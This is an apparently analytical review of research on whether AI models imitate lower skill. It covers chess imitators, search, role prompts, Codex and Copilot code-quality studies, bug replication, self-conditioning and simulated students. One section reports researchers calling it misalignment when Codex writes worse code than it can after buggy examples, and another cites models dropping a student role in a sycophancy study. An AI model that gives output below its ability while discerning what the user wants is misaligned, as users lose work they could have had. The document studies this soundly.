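| 1000–1099 | 65.3% | 63.7% |
| 1300–1399 | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| 1600–1699 | 70.4% | 66.1% |
| 1900–1999 | 73.0% | 66.1% |
| 2200 and above | 76.5% | 66.1% |

ChessMimic improved with every rating band, while Maia-2 levelled off. Johnson attributes the plateau to Maia-2's rating input, which treats all very high ratings alike. That explains why stated ratings of 2050 and 2850 give the same score, but not why the score was already flat between 1650 and 1950, where Maia-2 has a separate category for every hundred points. Within the range of ratings it distinguishes, a higher rating changes many of Maia-2's moves but barely increases the number of puzzles it solves.

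Each row of the table uses different weights, so ChessMimic's rise shows what further training on better games can do. It is not good evidence that asking for more skill works. The separation into bands may not be what gives ChessMimic its advantage over Maia-2, because the two systems also differ in architecture, loss function, training data and inputs. Training a single ChessMimic network for all ratings would have isolated the effect of the bands, but Johnson didn't do this.

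The step from the weakest network to the next band adds 12.7 percentage points, more than all the later steps together. The weakest network's low score is consistent with both of Johnson's explanations, faithful imitation of players who miss tactics and unfamiliarity with hard tactical positions. Most of the ChessMimic networks concentrated their probability on fewer moves in puzzles than in ordinary positions, but the weakest network spread it more widely. We would expect this from a network in unfamiliar positions, which gives some support to the second explanation, though weak players might also scatter their choices when they can't see the tactic.

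Separating the puzzles by type shows more about what limits the stronger networks. In a mate in three, for example, the solver delivers checkmate in three moves, and Johnson counted the puzzle as solved if the network found the first.

| Type of puzzle | Network for 1000–1099 | Network for 2200 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in one | 84.5% | 95.1% |
| Mate in two | 72.7% | 82.9% |
| Mate in three | 58.6% | 69.8% |
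| Mate in four | 48.4% | 56.0% |
| In-between move | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| Sacrifice | 28.3% | 43.2% |

An in-between move is an unexpected threat that a player makes before an obvious recapture. Accuracy on these puzzles more than doubled, so the top network clearly learned something from better games. But its accuracy fell steadily as the checkmates took more moves, and it missed most sacrifices, which usually pay off a few moves later. Imitating weak players can't explain these failures, because this network was trained on the strongest players.

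It can't account for all of them, because players above 2200 miss tactics too. Johnson also points out that a higher puzzle score doesn't necessarily mean a better imitation. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would need to know how often players in each rating band solve these puzzles.

### Can one pass through a network replace calculation?

A strong player often chooses a move by examining several continuations. The game record contains only the move, so an imitator without search has to predict the result of that calculation in one pass through its layers.

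Strong players are harder to predict than weak ones, and larger networks help more with predicting them. In Johnson's tests, increasing Maia-3 from 5 million to 79 million parameters raised its move-matching accuracy by 0.9 percentage points for players rated below 1000 and by 2.7 for players rated above 2200. Monroe and colleagues explain that weak play is inconsistent, which no model can change, whereas strong play is more consistent but takes a more sophisticated model to predict. Maia-3's accuracy in predicting very strong players' moves is up to 5 percentage points higher than that of earlier models without search, but this doesn't mean it plays as well as those players.

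A network trained on an engine's games can solve most tactical puzzles in one pass, without searching at the time of play. Monroe and colleagues trained a 191-million-parameter network with the Maia-3 architecture on games that the chess engine Leela had played against itself. The network learned to predict which moves Leela's search favoured. Playing its top move, it solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles. These were not Johnson's puzzles, so the figure isn't directly comparable with ChessMimic's 76.5%, and the network is about 20 times as large as one of ChessMimic's. Imitators of people are limited by their size and by what they can learn from human games, as well as by the lack of search.

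### Search that stays close to human play

If an imitator lacks calculation, adding some should bring it closer to strong players. In the first attempt, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave the original Maia a small search, and it predicted human moves less accurately. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that the result depends on how far the search may depart from the imitator's own predictions.

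They used Monte Carlo tree search, the method that AlphaZero uses. It builds a tree of possible continuations one path at a time. At each position on the path, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1).

Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, τ(a) is the probability the imitator gives to a, n(a) is the number of visits to a, and N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. When the path reaches a new position, the network estimates the outcome, and the program updates the averages along the path. After many paths, the agent chooses among moves according to how often the search visited them.

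The constant c controls the imitator's influence. With a very large c, the search reproduces the imitator's distribution, and as c approaches zero it simply picks the move with the best estimated result. Jacob and colleagues use an earlier mathematical result to describe this as a compromise. The search approximately finds the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(τ ‖ π).

The first term is the expected result. The second penalizes moving away from the imitator, using the same KL divergence as the earlier analysis of training loss. For a search of a given length, a larger c means a larger λ and a stronger pull towards human play.

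Jacob and colleagues tested this with 50 paths per move, using three of the original Maia models and a Go network they had trained on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows move-matching accuracy.

| Model and players | No search | Best setting of c | Weakest pull tested (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500, players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
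| Maia 1900, players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go network, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search helped most in imitating the strongest chess players, and it hurt most in imitating the weakest when it was only loosely constrained to play like a human. This probably explains the earlier result with Maia, because a search that mostly follows its own evaluations finds moves that a player rated 1100 would miss.

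Adding search makes the model slightly better at predicting human moves and much stronger at play. In 1,000-game matches against the same model without search, some search settings won more than 90% of the games while still predicting human moves better. Jacob and colleagues also found that search had a lower cross-entropy loss on human moves after they adjusted its output, so its whole distribution over moves came closer to what people play.

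Two observations about the Maia chess models suggest that search supplies some of what makes stronger players better. Search improved each model's accuracy even more when it was predicting players stronger than those in its training data. And although Maia 1900 generally played below the level of the people it imitated, it kept up with them in bullet chess, where players have very little time and must rely on intuition. It fell behind in slower games, where people have time to calculate.

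Jacob and colleagues didn't play their agents against people, but Allie later played against people in tests. Allie's search uses its network's predictions of moves and results, which the network learned to make only from human games. Allie also predicts how long a person would think about each position and searches a proportional number of paths, 50 on average. The comparison below is for opponents rated about 2500.

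| Version of Allie | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| Sampled moves, no search | 2136 |
| Top move at a stated 2500, no search | 2260 |
| Same amount of search in every position | 2318 |
| Search in proportion to predicted thinking time | 2528 |

The two searches used equal computation, so the last 210 points came from searching more in the positions where people think longest. For players rated 2300 and above, the adaptive search also made Allie better at predicting human moves. Search therefore let the model make moves that it could not produce in one pass, even when Zhang, Jacob and colleagues gave it the right rating, rather than just replacing human mistakes with an engine's choices.

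### The same limit in Go

Amateur Go ranks run from kyu grades up to dan grades, and the highest is 9 dan. In July 2024, the developers of KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human, released a network trained on human games that takes a rank as an input. It can also imitate professionals from a chosen year, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*.

KataGo's documentation, *Analysis Engine*, recommends one evaluation per move and sampling at temperature 1 for the closest match to a given rank. This should work up to the middle or high dan ranks, but above that the network may be too weak without search. With more search, it will usually be too strong to imitate weak players, because it solves tactics that they miss. KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare the network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" ("reading" means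 calculating ahead).

These descriptions come from the developers rather than from measurements, but they agree with earlier experience. According to a post in *KataGo v1.15.x*, the forum thread announcing the release, older programs trained on human games had reached 4 or 5 dan without search. Jacob and colleagues report that Go imitators stayed at a middling expert level on public servers, even when they had learned from much stronger players.

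To get stronger play in a human style, *Analysis Engine* suggests choosing each move with probability proportional to

human probability × exp(utility / 0.5).

The utility comes from KataGo's search, and a loss of 0.5 corresponds to about 25 percentage points of winning chances. Suppose 60% of players at some rank fall into a trap that loses this much, and 40% play a sound move. The formula lowers the probability of the trap from 60% to about 36%. If the trap lost twice as much, its probability would fall to 17%. A strange but equally sound move that people play once in a thousand games would remain rare. Korbak derived the same formula for training on human preferences, but KataGo applies it when choosing a move. According to KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes*, an example configuration that combines the human network with search plays at a very strong and possibly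 slightly superhuman level. The extra strength comes from the main engine, which did not learn from human games.

### Asking for a good result

Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea outside board games, conditioning on a result instead of a rating. The model learns from recordings in which each step includes the total reward still to come. The experimenter then specifies a high reward, and the model outputs the kind of action that preceded such rewards in the data. Specifying a reward higher than any in the recordings sometimes improves play further, as it did in the Atari game Seaquest.

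It can also fail badly when results depend on luck. By Bayes' rule, the model's probability for an action a, given a requested reward R, is

P(a | R) ∝ P(a) × P(R | a).

Suppose half the people in the data accept a guaranteed 5 points. The other half take a gamble that pays 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Only gamblers ever received 10 points, so a model asked for 10 will always gamble and earn 1 point on average, while a model asked for 5 would earn 5. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) analysed this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck* and proposed conditioning on outcomes that don't depend on chance, such as the average reward over similar recordings. A chess rating is already partly protected from luck because it summarises many games, so one lucky win hardly changes it.

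Labels on text can describe its quality. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had an automatic scorer rate the training text and put a good or bad marker before each segment. The model learned from both kinds, and the researchers then had it generate text following the good marker. This cut undesirable output, such as toxic language, by up to a factor of ten. However, the model already has the ability to avoid insults, so the experiment doesn't show that a label can make a model more capable.

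Labels on training documents can improve learning itself. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues placed the name of the source website before each document for most of the training. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched an ordinarily trained one while using 33% less data. Adding the name of an invented quiz website to the prompt also improved its answers to common-knowledge questions. The model had presumably never seen that site, so it must have responded to what the name suggested. Here, the prompt brought out knowledge the model already had.

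### Telling an assistant that it is an expert

Many users begin a prompt by telling an assistant that it is an expert. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of instruction in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They gave models from four families 162 roles and asked 2,410 factual questions. Overall, adding a role didn't improve accuracy. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on much harder questions, many at graduate level, and also found that expert roles brought no consistent benefit, even when the expertise matched the subject.

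These results seem to conflict with the finding that the "Professor Smith" prompt made a language model's answers more truthful. The difference is probably in how the models answer by default. A model that continues internet text often repeats popular misconceptions, so a prompt that suggests a careful author can make its answers more accurate. Post-training has already pushed assistants towards accurate answers, so calling one an expert adds little. Similarly, the skill vector in Karvonen's chess networks helped a great deal after random moves but only slightly in normal games.

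Zheng, Pei and colleagues found that picking the best role for each question would raise accuracy considerably, but their automatic methods for choosing a role often did no better than picking one at random. Much of the potential gain may be luck. If a model had a 5% chance of answering a question correctly under any role, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 162 roles would almost certainly produce the right answer. To show that a role helps with a question, an experimenter would have to choose it on one set of attempts and test it on another.

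## Do language models write worse when the text before them is poor?

Users who enter a chess rating or name a role tell the model how skilled to be. Most text has no such label, but a model can infer the writer's skill from the text so far. After a page of careless code, it should therefore predict more careless code.

### The Codex experiment

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* includes an early test of this. The researchers tested Codex, a series of GPT models that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. They used short programming problems, each with a description of the function to write and automatic checks. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of them on its first attempt.

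The researchers tested how earlier code affects what a model writes by giving it 158 problems, each with three versions of the prompt, at temperature 0.2. In one version, three correctly solved problems came before the new one. In another, the three solutions each had a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early or a single mistyped character. Code with such bugs often runs but gives wrong answers. The third version had no solved problems. The problem the model had to solve never appeared among its examples. In some prompts, the researchers also told the model, in a comment, to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

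Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and this gap grew with model size. The comment helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. The researchers plot the pass rates but don't give the differences as numbers.

The greater loss in larger models is hard to interpret, because small models had few correct answers to lose. Without any examples, Codex solved 13.2% of the problems at 300 million parameters and 28.8% at 12 billion. If buggy examples made each model lose a quarter of its correct answers, the loss would grow from 3.3 to 7.2 percentage points, even though both models were equally sensitive to bugs. The larger model would still fall further short of what it could do, which worried the researchers. They expected this problem to persist, and perhaps get worse, as models grew.

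### Misaligned or confused?

The researchers called this behaviour misalignment. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it gives output B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can distinguish cases where the user wants A from cases where the user wants B. A model that can't produce A is incompetent rather than misaligned.

The correct examples are fairly good evidence that Codex could produce better code. Three solutions to other problems help little with a new one, so a model that solves more problems after reading them probably had most of the ability already.

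The evidence that Codex could tell what the user wanted is weaker. The researchers assumed that they could easily fine-tune Codex to detect the comment asking for correct code. But even if Codex could detect the request, nothing in its training rewarded it for doing what comments ask. On GitHub, the code below a comment asking for correct code may be no better than usual. The researchers acknowledge that their definition has problems, and say Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help. They therefore expected it to follow insecure code with insecure code and biased code with biased code, however capable it was.

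One objection is that buggy prompts merely confuse the model. Their reply, that such bugs are common on GitHub, is reasonable for any one bug, but a file with three clearly described functions in a row, each subtly wrong, is probably much rarer. A prompt containing unusual but expertly written code would have tested the objection directly.

Codex may also have copied the bugs without inferring anything about the programmer. If a loop in one example stops a step early, a model that reuses the loop will repeat the mistake. Sorting the new bugs by type would help separate the two explanations. A model that has inferred that the programmer is careless should make many kinds of mistakes, while a model that copies should mostly repeat the kinds in its examples.

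### Does the author's name matter?

Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave the model less direct clues about the programmer. They looked for security holes in code written by GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool built on a descendant of Codex. One task was to write code that deletes a database entry. If the program pastes a visitor's input straight into the database command, an attacker can type in commands of their own, an attack known as SQL injection. The researchers changed small details of the prompt and counted how many of Copilot's suggestions had this hole.

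| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Name the lead author of a well-known Python library as the programmer | 4 of 25 |
| Name Hammond Pearce, the study's own lead author | 11 of 24 |
| Misspell words throughout | 13 of 23 |
| Delete the comment describing the task | 13 of 25 |
| Use "delete" in place of "remove" in the comment | 9 of 25 |
| Ask for secure code | 10 of 25 |
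| Add a comment that an SQL injection hole has been fixed | 12 of 25 |

The experiment is too small to show that a name affects security. The prompt with the well-known programmer's name had the fewest vulnerable suggestions, which could mean that the model inferred skill from the name. A difference this large between the two names would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But Pearce and colleagues tried many changes, and some changes unrelated to skill also raised the count. Across the original prompt and twelve variations, 37% of the suggestions were vulnerable, and the counts varied only a little more than they would by chance.

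Another of their results is weaker evidence than it first appears. When they asked Copilot to check whether a user was a moderator, 11 of 22 suggestions had passwords or similar credentials written into the code, which is unsafe. When the prompt already loaded the database credentials safely, only 1 of 22 did. Pearce and colleagues suggest that good practice in the prompt makes good practice in the completion more likely, because the two occur together in real code. However, the second prompt also gave Copilot the credentials, so there was less need to invent any. When they made the same improvement to the SQL injection prompt, where it doesn't help with the task, 8 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable, compared with 6 before.

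### Bugs that models may remember

A model can also reproduce a bug after good code, because it has seen that exact line in training or because people often make mistakes at that point. Studies of real bugs measure this effect separately from adaptation to a poor prompt, since they don't make the preceding code worse.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of bugs from Java projects, with their fixes. They gave seven language models the code up to each faulty line and asked them to continue it. In one case, GPT-3.5 made the same mistake as the original programmer, who had set up a second object using data from the first by writing p1 where the code needed p2.

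The researchers counted a completion as correct if it was closer to the fixed line and buggy if it was closer to the original, and they excluded completions that resembled neither. On average, each model produced 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones. The split is this even partly because the two versions of a line often differ by a few characters, so a completion that matches neither exactly may be classified almost at random. Exact matches are more informative. Across all seven models, 495 completions were identical to the fix and 415 to the bug.

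Guo and colleagues report that 44% of the buggy completions were identical to the historical bug. The share ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o, with an unweighted average of 37% across the seven models. GPT-4o reproduced 152 of the bugs exactly, but it also reproduced 151 of the fixes, so its training data may have included both versions of many of these well-known files.

The models were better at completing ordinary lines from the same projects. GPT-4, for example, reproduced 30% of them exactly but only 12% of the fixes. We would expect some difference even without memorisation, because the lines where programmers make mistakes are probably harder. Choosing among several completions didn't help much either. When Guo and colleagues took the completion most similar to those of the other models, about 51% of the completions that resembled either version were correct. As in chess,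 a vote removes only the errors that most voters don't share, and the models seem to share many of these errors.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested models whose training code is largely public on 16,899 pairs of buggy and fixed Java statements. They used a search tool to estimate whether each version appeared in that code, then asked the models for five completions per bug at temperature 0.8 and counted exact matches.

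In every group, the models produced the bug more often than the fix. This happened most when the training code contained only the bug, and least when it contained neither version. Including the fix in the training code helped surprisingly little. Models of 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters behaved almost the same way.

Memorizing particular lines can't be the whole explanation, because bugs also outnumbered fixes where the model had apparently seen neither. The models may have learned how programmers tend to continue such code. Each bug is what a programmer first wrote there, and the preceding lines may not show that it was wrong. The effect of seeing a bug in training is also uncertain. Bugs that appeared in the training code without their fixes had lasted an average of 14,152 commits (recorded changes to the project), compared with 4,735 for bug-fix pairs the model hadn't seen. Bugs that survive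 so long may be unusually natural mistakes, which a model would tend to make anyway.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two versions. The table shows two of their measures for one model, StarCoder2-7B. The first uses the average log probability of the tokens in the line, and the second only the least probable token.

| Version in the training code | Share of all pairs | Fix preferred, by average | Fix preferred, by least probable token |
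|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 14% | 62% | 68% |
| Both | 13% | 51% | 73% |
| Neither | 67% | 57% | 76% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 44% | 78% |

The second measure favours the fix in every group, so the researchers conclude that the model "knows" the fix should be more probable but often outputs the bug anyway. That conclusion seems too strong. The least probable token doesn't determine how likely the model is to write the whole line, and a longer line has more chances to contain an improbable token. Where the model had seen only the fix, fixes tended to be longer than bugs, and the second measure favoured them least. The average is closer to what determines the output, and it shifts towards the bug when the model has seen only the bug.

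For pairs where the model had seen neither version, the average still slightly favours the fix, even though the completions matched the bug more often. These results may be compatible. In most pairs, both lines are probably too unlikely to appear in five attempts, so the matches come from the few lines that are easy to predict, and those may more often be the buggy ones.

### Middle layers with better answers

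In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for direct evidence that a model copies a wrong answer even when it has a better one. They gave language models a list of labelled examples and asked them to label one more. The tasks included classifying sentences as positive or negative and sorting news by topic. In some lists, the researchers swapped the labels consistently, so that every example of one class had the same wrong label. After 40 wrongly labelled examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points lower than after 40 correctly labelled ones.

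The first test was whether the model was confused or was copying the wrong labels in its examples. In tasks with three or more labels, a confused model should choose among the wrong labels at random. Instead, as the number of examples grew, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples had used for that class. With 40 examples, it did so about twice as often as with none.

A model normally converts only its last layer's result into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's result, to show what the model would output if it stopped there. Through the early layers, accuracy rose similarly after true and false examples. Then, at roughly the same depth in almost every task, the two accuracies diverged. Accuracy usually kept rising after true examples but fell after false ones. The table gives averages over 14 tasks.

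| Model | True examples | False examples | False examples, late layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% |

Skipping the late layers recovered more than a third of GPT-J's loss but much less of the other models' losses. GPT-NeoX's gain is small enough to be due to chance. Halawi and colleagues found the same general pattern in all 11 models they tested, including three instruction-tuned ones.

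To find the cause, the researchers removed only GPT-J's late attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text. This worked about as well as skipping the late layers entirely. Some of these heads attended to earlier examples of the same class and made their label more probable. In a list that labelled tomatoes, garlic and kale as "sport", for example, one head made the model more likely to label beet as "sport". The researchers picked the five heads in GPT-J that did this most clearly on an invented task. Removing them narrowed the accuracy gap between true and false examples by an average of 38.9% over the 14 real tasks, with little harm to accuracy after true examples. Removing five random heads barely helped.

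Following the false labels may not be an error. A person who read 40 reviews with the labels reversed might conclude that "negative" means positive in this list, and answer accordingly. But GPT-J also lost accuracy, about half as much, when half the labels were right or when the labels were random, and neither kind of list has a consistent rule to follow. Skipping the late layers helped in these cases too.

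The logit lens result is stronger evidence than Maia-2's retrained output layers that a model can make errors despite retaining the relevant knowledge, because the logit lens requires no training. It reads a better answer from the same pass through the network that produces the worse one. But the tasks were easy, and the models could do many of them without any examples. The method also doesn't show that GPT-J infers that the writer is poor, because attention heads that copy labels could explain much of the effect.

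### One bad example among several

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks that a model can't do without examples. In one, the model had to work out which arithmetic operation the examples used. In the other, it had to learn invented words, such as a made-up phrase for "red hat". The researchers corrupted one example in each list.

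The bad example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when seven of the eight examples were right. In the arithmetic task, when the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B. Like GPT-J, these models were mostly copying an error rather than making random ones.

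A good predictor would do some of this too. If one example in eight is wrong, the next answer may also be wrong, and a model that reproduced errors at that rate would follow the bad rule 12.5% of the time. The average loss is close to this, but the largest losses are far greater. The effect also depended on the bad example's position in the list, which shouldn't matter to a good predictor because the examples were independent and equally informative.

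Linear probes detected both the right rule and the corrupted one, most clearly in the early and middle layers, but the models' predictions became confident only in the late layers. Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-J's middle layers could already give a better answer, whereas the middle layers in this study held evidence for both answers and did not yet favor either. Some early and middle heads attended too much to certain positions, and some late heads shifted support from the right rule to the wrong one. Masking a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%.

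### When the earlier errors are the model's own

A model working on a long task reads its own earlier output as part of the context. If poor text leads to more poor text, one mistake could make the next more likely.

Even a constant error rate makes long tasks hard. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy, that falls to about 50% after 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They scored each turn by whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

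Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, any fall must come from the length of the text. Larger size fixed that problem, and models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 stayed almost perfect. But even these models became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose.

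Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and compare it to a drift towards a personality that makes errors. We would expect this from a model that infers its author's skill from the text so far. A simpler possibility is that the model does worse because, when the earlier totals don't fit the words, it is less clear whether to add to the last total or work everything out again.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of up to 400 records, answering without reasoning first. For each record, the model had to write a counter, copy a code and add two numbers, and Serval scored these parts separately. When Serval set a counter in the model's own history 10 too high, the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the last valid value before each later message, it returned to the right count in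 all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

In another experiment, Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, and the counter eventually failed in every run. On one of the two computers Serval used, 63% of all lines had a wrong counter, but the model got 0.58% of the sums and codes wrong, compared with 0.77% without the irrelevant text. If it had inferred from the wrong counters that the clerk was careless, it should have made more mistakes in the sums and codes too. Given the uncertainty, the results are also compatible with an increase in those mistakes of about a fifth on that computer and of up to 62% on the other, but any effect on the sums and codes was far smaller than the effect on the counter.

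This suggests that the model carried a wrong value forward instead of adopting a generally lower standard. It doesn't rule out a lower standard, because a single miscount followed by correct counting from the wrong number isn't a sign of unusual carelessness. The random mistakes in Sinha and colleagues' histories are better evidence of low skill. A useful experiment would fill the history with wrong sums and then test whether the model also does worse at something unrelated, such as spelling.

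Self-conditioning may matter outside such simple tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failures on three tests of AI agents, looking for cases where an agent kept repeating or building on its mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures on one test, 33% on another and 48% on the third resembled self-conditioning. The figures are rough because an agent may also repeat itself when it doesn't know what else to try.

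### Does reasoning first prevent it?

Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable regardless of the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers offer two explanations. One is that these models had been through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The other is that the models' earlier reasoning wasn't in their input, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Either could be right, but writing out the steps isn't enough on its own, because past errors still lowered the accuracy of ordinary models prompted to reason step by step. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes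 while checking.

Removing old turns from the context worked better for models that didn't reason first. Unlike fine-tuning on wrong answers, a poor context doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the text can remove its effect. This suits only tasks in which the model doesn't need the older text.

Many of today's leading models reason before answering and have had extensive reinforcement learning, so their own past errors should affect them less than they affected the ordinary models in these tests. But the direct evidence for this comes from one family of models on one arithmetic task, where a model can ignore its own earlier answers if it works out the total again. A programming assistant can't ignore the user's code in the same way, because it has to follow the existing names, formats and conventions, and a bug may look like one of them.

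Code completion often has to be almost instant, which leaves little time for reasoning. Guo and colleagues found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did well on lines with a history of bugs, but considered them too slow for code completion. Programmers may therefore get suggestions from a faster model that tends to copy errors a slower one would avoid.

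## Can modern assistants act as less able people, and do they do so unasked?

An assistant that imitates a pupil, including the pupil's mistakes, could help trainee teachers practise and help test designers predict which questions pupils will find hard. Assistants have no rating input like Maia-2's, so people usually describe the pupil in the prompt.

### Fifth-graders who score 97%

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had six models take a Norwegian reading test. They had 71,789 answers from 2,359 pupils in grades 4 to 6, covering 750 questions about 156 texts. The prompt told each model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would and said that the pupil might not always be right. GPT-5.4 still averaged 97.4%, and the other five models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%, while the pupils averaged 68.7%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer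 to the pupils' than any model did.

The word "typical" may explain part of this. A model that always gives the most common answer would outscore most pupils, just as the chess models outplayed their experts by choosing the most probable move. The temperature of 0.7 explains less. If 69% of pupils chose the right answer and the rest all chose the same wrong one, a model that had learned these percentages would be right about 76% of the time at that temperature, not 97%. Balog and Bakken also told two models to act as a below-average pupil. One largely failed to follow the instruction, and the other still didn't match the pupils well.

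They solved this by withholding most of the text, because limited working memory is one thing that makes reading hard for children. In one version, the model reads the text and notes up to four facts before it sees any question. In the other, it sees the question first and notes up to two facts that seem relevant. The program then removes the text, and the model answers from its notes.

| Who answered | Gap from the pupils' average score | Correlation with how hard pupils found each question |
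|---|---|---|
| A second group of pupils | 2.6 points | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt only | 28.7 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, two facts for each question | 27.1 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4, four facts noted in advance | 12.9 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt only | 27.9 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, two facts for each question | 23.8 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, four facts noted in advance | 3.7 | 0.30 |

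With four facts, Llama's average score came close to the pupils', but it didn't tend to get the same questions wrong. Random guessing matched the pupils' pattern of errors better, presumably because questions with more options are harder for guessers and pupils alike. Keeping the most important facts rather than a random selection also made little difference. The model makes more mistakes because the experimenters removed information, which made it really less able, and not because it has learned to read like a child.

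### Simulated students who know too much

Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared reasoning instead of scores. Ten students had solved chemistry problems while saying what they were thinking, and GPT-4.1 had to produce a novice's next remark. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed more neatly from what came before. When a student had said only "Two atoms", the model laid out the whole calculation.

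They also asked GPT-4.1 how likely the student was to get the next step right. Students succeeded on about 36% of steps, but the model's average forecast was 69%, rising to 83% when it also saw the problem and the student's earlier work. Its yes-or-no forecasts were less inflated, predicting success on 42% of steps without that context and 56% with it. Neither kind of forecast was much better than chance at identifying the steps that went wrong, so GPT-4.1 has trouble predicting students' errors as well as staying in the role.

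*Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) found a similar weakness in mathematics. Every model it tested was much better at solving problems than at reproducing students' wrong answers. One model solved 92.4% of the problems but reproduced only 66.3% of the wrong answers, and another solved 74.1% and reproduced 40.6%. Some of this gap is expected, as with blunders in chess, because a problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones.

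Assistants also tend to abandon a mistake they have been given. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) told seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer. For example, a student who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will get 63 for 82 − 25. A simulated teacher then explained the student's misconception, explained a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong. A student who really held the misconception should switch to the right answer mainly when the teacher explains that misconception. Llama-3.3-70B switched 91% of the time in that case, 89% when the teacher explained a different misconception, and 73% when the teacher said only that the answer was wrong. Qwen3-4B switched more than 90% of the time in all three cases.

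The prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which made the test harder than necessary because they had to infer what the student believed. Even so, a student who doesn't understand borrowing would rarely reach 57 just because a teacher said 63 was wrong. The models seem to have solved the problem again using knowledge the student lacks.

### Java errors that pass for students' work

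Results are more favourable in programming. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer 37 beginners' exercises and to include in each answer exactly one logical error that a student might make. Two of the researchers then judged a mix of student and generated programs without knowing which were which. They took 83.7% of Claude Sonnet 4's programs for students' work and rated its errors more plausible than the students' own (4.27 out of 5, against 3.78).

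The 83.7% is hard to interpret because Keramati and colleagues don't report how often the judges recognised the real students' programs. Judges who answered "student" most of the time would produce a similar figure. Claude also made a different mix of errors from the students. Faulty conditions, such as a wrong comparison in an "if" statement, made up 46% of Claude's errors and 25% of the students'. Only 7% of Claude's errors fitted none of the named categories, compared with 28% of the students'. GPT-5 imitated the students less closely than Claude did. Depending on the prompt, its programs were on average 81 to 101 edits away from the nearest student program, compared with 16 to 25 for Claude's.

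This task is easier than the reading test because the model only had to put one fault in a program, not judge whether a student would fail. To do that and keep the rest of the program sound, it almost certainly had to know what a correct version looks like. This is a fairly clear case of a model making an error while still knowing how to avoid it, but it did so because the prompt asked for it.

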